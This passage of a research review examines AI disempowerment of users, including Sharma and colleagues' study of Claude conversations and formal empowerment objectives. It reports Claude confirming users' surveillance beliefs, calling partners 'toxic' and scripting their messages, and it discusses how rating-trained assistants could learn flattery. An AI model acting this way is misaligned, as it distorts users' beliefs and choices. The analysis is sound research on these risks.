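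"Situational" means that the definition takes a person's circumstances as given. A prisoner can count as empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values within it. So can a borrower in Bangladesh whose husband takes her loan, if she understands what he is doing and responds according to her values. Kabeer would ask whether she could have kept the money. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave the question of how AI might narrow people's options to future research.

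Losing a skill isn't always disempowering either. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, they argue, because she can still perceive the world accurately and act on her values.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, judgments or actions. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. Doctors could disempower patients because they control prescriptions and shape what patients believe about their own health. Whether a patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in her own interest.

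The researchers count disempowerment as *actualized* only if the conversation contains signs of it. For example, a user might say that she acted on a false belief Claude had encouraged, or that she regretted sending a message Claude had written.

They also recorded four amplifying factors, which might make disempowerment more likely but don't count as disempowerment themselves:

- authority projection, in which a user treats Claude as a superior (some called it "Master")
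- attachment, such as treating Claude as a romantic partner
- reliance and dependency, as when a user asks whether to shower or eat first
- vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or the loss of a home

Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were more severe. Part of this link may come from the method, since the same model judged both from the same transcript.

### Rating conversations that nobody read

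The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used Clio, a system in which language models process the transcripts and researchers see only statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" on the three distortions and four amplifying factors.

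To check the ratings, a person rated 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Users had shared these conversations with Anthropic by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would do so for every human rating except "severe". In a separate test, the first filter discarded about 12% of the conversations in which Opus would have found moderate or severe distortion potential.

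Errors matter a lot when counting something rare. Opus found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of them. If it had wrongly rated just 1% of the filtered conversations as severe, those errors alone would have produced about 1,100 cases. Fifty test conversations are too few to rule out such an error rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

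The privacy rules also prevented researchers from reading a puzzling transcript to check whether Opus had interpreted it correctly, following a user across conversations, or asking anyone what happened next. The researchers noticed during development that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

### How often it happened

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own account of the research:

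| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but at this rate an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The rates also varied widely by subject. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health. Software development made up about 40% of use and had very little such potential, so the low overall rates partly reflect how much people use Claude to write code.

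In some of the severe cases, Claude told users who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". More often, the belief at risk of distortion was about what another person thought or felt. In cases of potential value distortion, Claude typically judged someone's character, for instance by calling a partner "toxic", and told the user what to do about it. In cases of potential action distortion, it wrote complete messages to romantic interests, sometimes with emoji and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users usually asked for these responses and rarely objected to them.

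Some of these conversations may have helped people. Suppose Vasanti, who saw her husband's violence as something women have to endure, had asked Claude whether she was wrong to be unhappy. If Claude had called her husband abusive and told her to leave, Opus might well have recorded potential value distortion. The same advice could mislead a user who had described an ordinary quarrel unfairly, and it's often impossible to tell the two cases apart from a transcript that gives only one side.

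Opus flagged signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actualized action distortion in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret a message never return to say so. That is plausible, but they had only a few confirmed examples to check these ratings against.

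They also had no comparison with other sources of advice. Friends also advise each other to leave their partners, and nobody knows how often Opus would find disempowerment potential in transcripts of those conversations.

### A rising trend and high ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%.

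Users were discussing riskier subjects more often, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, and Anthropic reports that its newer models have generally flattered users less. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the rated sample. The data can't separate these explanations.

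Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. This suggests that they did not find these conversations unpleasant. A model trained to earn high ratings might therefore learn to produce more of them.

The ratings don't show that users preferred to be disempowered. Users never saw what Claude might have said instead, and they rated the whole conversation, which may have been useful in other ways. They also usually hadn't yet seen the results of Claude's advice, such as how a sister replied to a message.

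High ratings are weakest as evidence that a conversation left the user's beliefs accurate, because a user who has accepted a false belief has no reason to rate the conversation lower for it. Conversations with signs of actualized reality distortion had above-average ratings, while those with signs of actualized action distortion had below-average ratings. The lower ratings are partly a result of how action distortion was identified, since regret is one of its signs.

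Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use during training to score possible responses by what people tend to prefer. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to draw disempowering responses and selected the responses that the model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering responses. So training on such scores might not make the problem worse, but it probably wouldn't solve it.

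### A message that someone else wrote

Suppose a woman could answer her partner in four ways, each leading to a different outcome, so her channel capacity is 2 bits. If she asks Claude for a reply and sends it unchanged, her capacity is still 2 bits, because she could have sent any of the other three answers.

Effective empowerment doesn't reliably distinguish her choices from Claude's either. If Claude's drafts are spread evenly over the four replies and she always sends what it writes, her messages give 2 bits of information about what happens next, the same score as if she had chosen among the replies herself. If the calculation treats each draft as part of the situation she faces, the score falls to 0 bits, as it would if she always wrote the same reply herself and meant it.

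Sharma and colleagues ask instead whether the reply expresses her values. If she knows what she wants to say but can't find the words, Claude's draft may express it better than anything she could write. If she sends it only because it sounds confident, she may not really have made the choice, even though she has lost no options. Self-determination theory has a similar criterion, whether a person endorses her reasons for acting. A rule like the one in Ellis and colleagues' coding assistant might leave more of the message for her to write, but only where her words are hard to predict.

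Research on creative tools suggests that people notice some of this difference themselves. In a small exploratory study reported in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), participants rated their sense of agency at 4.09 on average but their authorship at only 2.75. They felt they had directed the tool but were less sure they had made the result. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt less ownership of text that did not sound like them.

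*Vibe Interventions* (2026) describes earlier research in which people felt less ownership of text they wrote with AI than of text they wrote alone. Their sense of ownership increased when they had more influence over the text, but not when it was personalized for them. These studies measure feelings, and people can misjudge their authorship just as they can misjudge their control. Still, if a person doesn't recognize a message as her own, that is some evidence that it wasn't the one she wanted to send.

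### Advice, reliance and skill

Experiments can show effects that don't appear in transcripts. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute ran a trial with 2,302 people for *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the model GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked two weeks afterwards, and the figure was 60% even for serious problems and high-stakes recommendations. Taking advice can be a considered choice, so this doesn't mean that those people were disempowered, but it makes it harder to assume that people don't act on their conversations with Claude.

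AI systems can also be very persuasive when someone asks them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI systems changed people's political views more than elite debaters did and were over three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that an assistant that remembers a user's values might distort those values less. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested personalization, but not whether it has this benefit. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the models used a survey the person had filled in or remembered earlier conversations. Participants' views of how close, competent and useful the AI was changed mainly with repeated use, not with personalization.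 Seeking advice from the AI could also affect how willing they said they were to ask other people for advice. Five days is longer than most such experiments last, but far too short to show the effects of consulting an assistant about every quarrel for years.

The clearest evidence of lost ability comes from Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They randomly gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning and set three more. The others worked without AI throughout. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treated skipping a problem as giving up. These are the results for the last three problems:

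| Task | Solved: AI group | Solved: others | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weaker participants could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they instead used a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six percentage points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

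The group without AI also had more practice, so the results may reflect skills people didn't build more than skills they lost. Either would matter if a company withdrew the assistant, as in the earlier choice between doing a woman's work for her and teaching her to do it. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, doing worse at fractions isn't disempowering in itself, but doing worse at reading comes closer because people need to read well to check what an assistant tells them.

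The effect seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the ones who asked for hints may simply have been more determined. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately after removing the AI, and they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

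## What the AI objectives leave out, and whether it can be added

Borrowers in Bangladesh, nursing-home residents and users of Claude gained or lost different things, and no single measure covers them all. In the table, "yes" means a measure's result depends on the feature, "partly" means it does so indirectly or only in some cases, and "no" means it doesn't. For Heitzig and Potham's objective, the table uses the revised version from their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

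| Measure | Real options | Awareness of them | Importance of the choice | Freedom from pressure | Own reasons | Collective action | Independence from the giver | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabeer's framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agriculture index | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Psychological empowerment | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
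| Channel capacity | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Effective empowerment | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Heitzig and Potham's power metric | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Study by Sharma and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |

Kabeer's row looks best partly because her framework doesn't have to produce a number. A researcher using it has to find out whether a woman could have refused, which may take weeks in her village.

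The columns may not be parts of one quantity. Garnett's *Unity and Disunity in the Positive Tradition* describes a similar variety in what philosophers call positive freedom. Philosophers use the term for options a person can actually exercise, collective self-determination, psychological self-government and flourishing. They usually treat the absence of coercion and the absence of domination by others as further kinds of freedom. If these are separate goods, adding one of them to an AI objective may not help with the rest.

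### Counting the options a person knows about

A simple way to add awareness to the objective is to calculate capacity only over the actions a person knows she can take. An assistant would then be rewarded for telling a resident how to influence her town council, but not for installing a button that nobody knows about.

But this would still give full credit to a newcomer who has heard of petitions and marches but doesn't know which works on whom. Heitzig and Potham's metric handles her case better because it depends on how likely she would be to get each result if she tried. If there are two possible results and she has an even chance of getting whichever one she tries for, she has −1 bit of power. Once someone explains which method works on whom, she has 1 bit. The metric also gives no credit for falsely believing that a button will stop the noise, because pressing it has no effect.

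In exchange, the assistant needs a model of what the person believes. Heitzig and Potham suggest one that combines habits with imperfect reasoning and includes what people expect of one another. How well the person reasons could vary with the situation, so an assistant might gain by postponing a decision until a tired user has slept.

Finding out what someone believes is difficult. If a woman never opens a certain door, she may not know that it is unlocked, or she may not want anything behind it. An assistant can't tell from her behavior which is true without assuming something about what she wants, and the main attraction of the objective was that it avoided such assumptions. The assistant could tell her that the door is unlocked, but this wouldn't work for a thousand doors because nobody wants to hear about that many.

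### Deciding which options matter

Ignoring importance can lead to absurd results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues imagine a person with four possible goals and an assistant that can offer her one of two interfaces. The first has seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals, so she can't reach any of them. She can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives a capacity of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The second interface lets her reach whichever goal she has, but its capacity is only 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity would choose the first.

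Economists ran into the same problem when they tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom each set offers. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only one method, which is to count the options. The axioms are roughly these:

- All sets with only one option offer the same amount of freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
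- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose one woman's only option is to marry Karim in a red sari, and another's is to stay single. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each also gains the option of marrying Karim in a blue sari, they are still equally free by the third axiom, although the first woman can choose only the color of her sari and the second can refuse the marriage. The third axiom seems the best one to give up, because the value of a new option depends on which options a person already has.

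The obvious repair is to give each goal a weight, which in Heitzig and Potham's formula would mean multiplying each goal's contribution by its weight before adding the contributions up. Suppose one woman can wear any of eight saris but has to marry, while another owns one sari but can marry or refuse. If each sari has a weight of 1 and each of the two marriage outcomes has a weight of w, the women's totals are 8 + w and 1 + 2w. The woman who can refuse has the higher total only if w is greater than 7. If the other woman had 80 saris, w would have to be greater than 79.

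So a designer can't choose the weight for marriage without deciding how finely to divide everything else. Giving each area of life a fixed weight, as the agriculture index does, avoids this problem, but the designer must still choose the areas.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the result. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But then a difference between two saris counts as much as any other difference that the robot's model can represent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot could manipulate the choice of goals if it had any influence over it.

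Equal weights are not neutral either, since they are still a choice. The guarantee in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* depends on treating every way of valuing the world as equally likely.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a robot could adjust the weights on a person's goals as it learns what she wants, which would place it somewhere between a purely empowering assistant and one that infers goals. But it would then protect her other options less. Suppose she can reach four goals and their weights add up to 4. If the weights are equal, losing every goal except the one she wants reduces her power from 2 bits to 0. If the robot has given that goal a weight of 3.7, the same loss reduces her power only from 2 bits to 1.89. If the robot is wrong about what she wants, or she changes her mind, it will have given away options that she needed.

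Combining freedom with a person's preferences also raises a formal difficulty. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that a ranking that gives weight to both can be transitive (if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C) only if the person already prefers the sets that offer more freedom. In that case, freedom has value only as a means to what she prefers.

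If someone else sets the weights, that person's values enter the objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes how critics of liberalism use the idea of freedom as self-realization to justify state intervention that liberals would normally reject. A designer who claims to know which choices really matter to a woman could justify a lot of interference in the same way. It would probably be better to let the people affected set the weights for broad areas of life, as the women's groups in Mahila Samakhya chose their own priorities. Even then, a village might adopt the weights its men prefer.

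### Counting punished options as lost

A longer horizon captures violence only if the violence removes later options. One could instead count every punished option as lost. A woman whose husband beats her for three of the four uses of her loan would then score 0 bits instead of 2, which is much closer to her actual situation.

A less drastic version lists each use of the loan twice, once on its own and once with the condition that she comes to no harm. Without the threat, she can reach all eight goals, so her power is 3 bits. With the threat, she can still reach the four goals that have no condition, but only one of the four that require her to be unharmed, so her power falls to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. This version therefore partly counts her ability to defy him.

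In both versions, someone has to decide what counts as punishment. If an option counts as lost whenever choosing it brings punishment, a prison sentence for wife-beating disempowers a husband in the same way that his beatings disempower his wife.

Threats are also hard to distinguish from offers. Suppose a landlord charges $90 a month to tenants who vote for his candidate and $100 to those who don't. If the rent used to be $90, he is threatening them, and if it used to be $100, he is bribing them. The tenants' actions and the results are the same in both cases, so any score based on them is the same too. To tell the cases apart, one has to know what rent the tenants were entitled to, which isn't a fact about their options.

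### Why motives can't be recovered from behavior

Du and colleagues write that their objective "preserves the person's autonomy". It may preserve her options. But if autonomy means acting for reasons of one's own, an objective built only from actions and outcomes can't register whether she has it. The proof is short:

1. Take any score that depends only on what follows from each action and on how a person acts, or would act, in each situation.
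2. Take two people who are alike in all of this and differ only in why they act.
3. The score has the same inputs for both people, so it has the same value.

The two farmers who always grow rice, one from conviction and the other from fear of gossip, can be such a pair. A more complicated formula or more observations won't help distinguish them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about goals. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behavior, watching someone can reveal at most 1 bit about which goal she has. By the same reasoning, if two motives lead to the same behavior, watching her reveals 0 bits about which motive she has.

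Motives usually make a difference to what people do in some setting. A farmer who grows rice because she fears gossip might plant vegetables if she moved to a village where nobody knew her. This is why the changed views of Bangladeshi women who had worked in Malaysia were useful evidence. But an assistant can't move a woman to another village to find out why she grows rice, and if she acts from guilt, she may still feel guilty there.

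A stronger objection is that answering a question is also an action. If one farmer says she thinks rice is right and the other says she is afraid, they no longer behave alike. But a measure of information doesn't depend on what their answers mean. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that lets people reach either of two goals 90% of the time. If someone rewires it so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, people never get what they want, but the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits of information about their goals. Likewise, the score would not change if "yes" and "no" traded meanings. Someone has to interpret the farmers' answers, and the formulas were designed to work without interpretation.

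### Power for groups

Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power by its ability to reach collective goals, and then combine the power of all groups instead of all individuals. They don't develop the idea, but it could solve a problem that channel capacity can't.

The twelve women who needed eight signatures to get a well repaired had 1 bit of joint capacity even before they met. Goal-based power depends instead on what they would do if they tried. Suppose each woman has a 50% chance of signing when she doubts the others, and a 90% chance when a savings group has given them reason to trust one another. Their chance of getting at least eight signatures rises from 19% to over 99%, so goal-based power would reflect what the savings group changed.

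The number of groups is a practical obstacle. Twelve women can form 4,095 groups, counting each woman alone as a group, and forty borrowers can form more than a trillion. Most of these groups would have no common purpose, so someone would have to choose which to include.

That choice is political, because men who keep women out of a market are also a group, and their ability to exclude women is collective power. An objective that favors the weakest groups would give the men's power less weight, but only if the designer had included the women as a group. Heitzig and Potham also say that they did not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power, which is much of what feminists and development writers have meant by "empowerment".

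### Help that can end, and effects that last

Heitzig and Potham discourage dependence by assuming that the robot might fail or turn hostile. This assumption covers accidents better than it covers a provider who withholds help only when a woman wants something the provider dislikes. For that case, one could count only what she could still do if the provider opposed her.

This stricter test expresses the ideal of freedom from domination, but it is too strict to use alone. By this test, electricity would add almost nothing to anyone's power, because a hostile company could cut it off. The calculation has to include how easily the provider could interfere and whether it has a reason to. Both are hard to estimate, especially for the provider's own assistant.

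AI objectives may not need a separate change to account for the lasting effects of past control. A rat that has learned to sit still is less likely to escape a shock than one that hasn't, even if both have the same way out. Heitzig and Potham's metric would reflect this difference if the model of the rats' behavior were accurate, whereas channel capacity would be the same for both rats.

### The case for a formal measure

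All these repairs bring back some of the judgment that the formal measures were meant to avoid. But surveys have serious weaknesses too. Answers often can't be compared across countries, spouses give contradictory answers, and the choice of questions may reflect a funder's priorities more than those of the people answering.

A formal measure of empowerment requires no interviews, so an assistant can calculate it before every action. Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant without human feedback. Researchers can also apply the measure to bystanders whom nobody would think to survey, as in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*.

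The most important advantage of a formal measure is that it can detect a loss nobody reports, such as a husband's control of his wife's loan when she says she is content, and it requires no judgment about what she ought to want. An assistant that protected the options of the secluded women in Orissa would keep it possible for them to go out, but would have no reason to persuade them to. This restraint matters because outsiders have often been wrong about what would improve other people's lives.

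The claim that bits are comparable across situations needs more caution, because two bits in one village equal two bits in another only if actions and results are described in the same detail in both. Formal measures also disagree with one another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In only 58% of the environments, the state with the highest capacity was also the state where outcomes revealed the most about people's goals, although every possible outcome was something a person might want.

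### Asking people

No formula based on actions and outcomes can recover which choices matter to people or why they act. People can report both, so asking them is the natural complement to a formal measure. Sharma and colleagues go further and argue that each person has to discover her own values, and that an assistant may disempower her by substituting its judgment for hers, even if the aim is to help.

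The danger is in rewarding the assistant for the answers, because training on people's ratings can encourage flattery. Sharma and colleagues add that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations might instead reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. Under their definition, deferring isn't disempowering in itself, so one can't tell from a rating whether the user lost anything.

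An assistant could also raise people's ratings of their own control by lowering their expectations. If it pleasantly makes all the small decisions in a nursing-home resident's day, such as when she eats, she may come to rate her control as high because she has stopped thinking of those decisions as hers. This could happen without anyone intending it, because training on those ratings would favor whatever behavior raised them. The result would be the same kind of contentment that makes surveys of subordinated women so hard to interpret.

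As a precaution, developers can use people's answers to check an assistant but not to train it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose such a check, based on how often users achieve what they were trying to do and the average number of goals an interaction satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are eight possible goals and each interaction satisfies one of them. If users get the one they wanted 80% of the time, the outcomes carry at least 1.72 bits of information about their goals. If an update reduces the success rate to 50%, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.60 bits, which should alert the developers. The check requires a record of what each user wanted, so someone still has to ask or infer it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the result as a reward, because that would corrupt the measurement. A company that kept retraining its assistant until the results looked good would corrupt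 it in much the same way, but more slowly. Independent researchers should probably ask the questions, and ask some of them weeks later, when people have seen the results of the assistant's advice.

A formal measure could also limit what an assistant does without being its goal. Heitzig and Potham describe an assistant that carries out its user's requests but may not take actions that reduce human power in the long run. The user supplies the purpose, and the limit protects options that neither the user nor the assistant was thinking about. With a single user, though, a strict limit would stop the woman with savings for eight possible trips from ever buying a ticket. The rule would need an exception for options she gives up herself, and the assistant would have to judge whether she gave them up freely.
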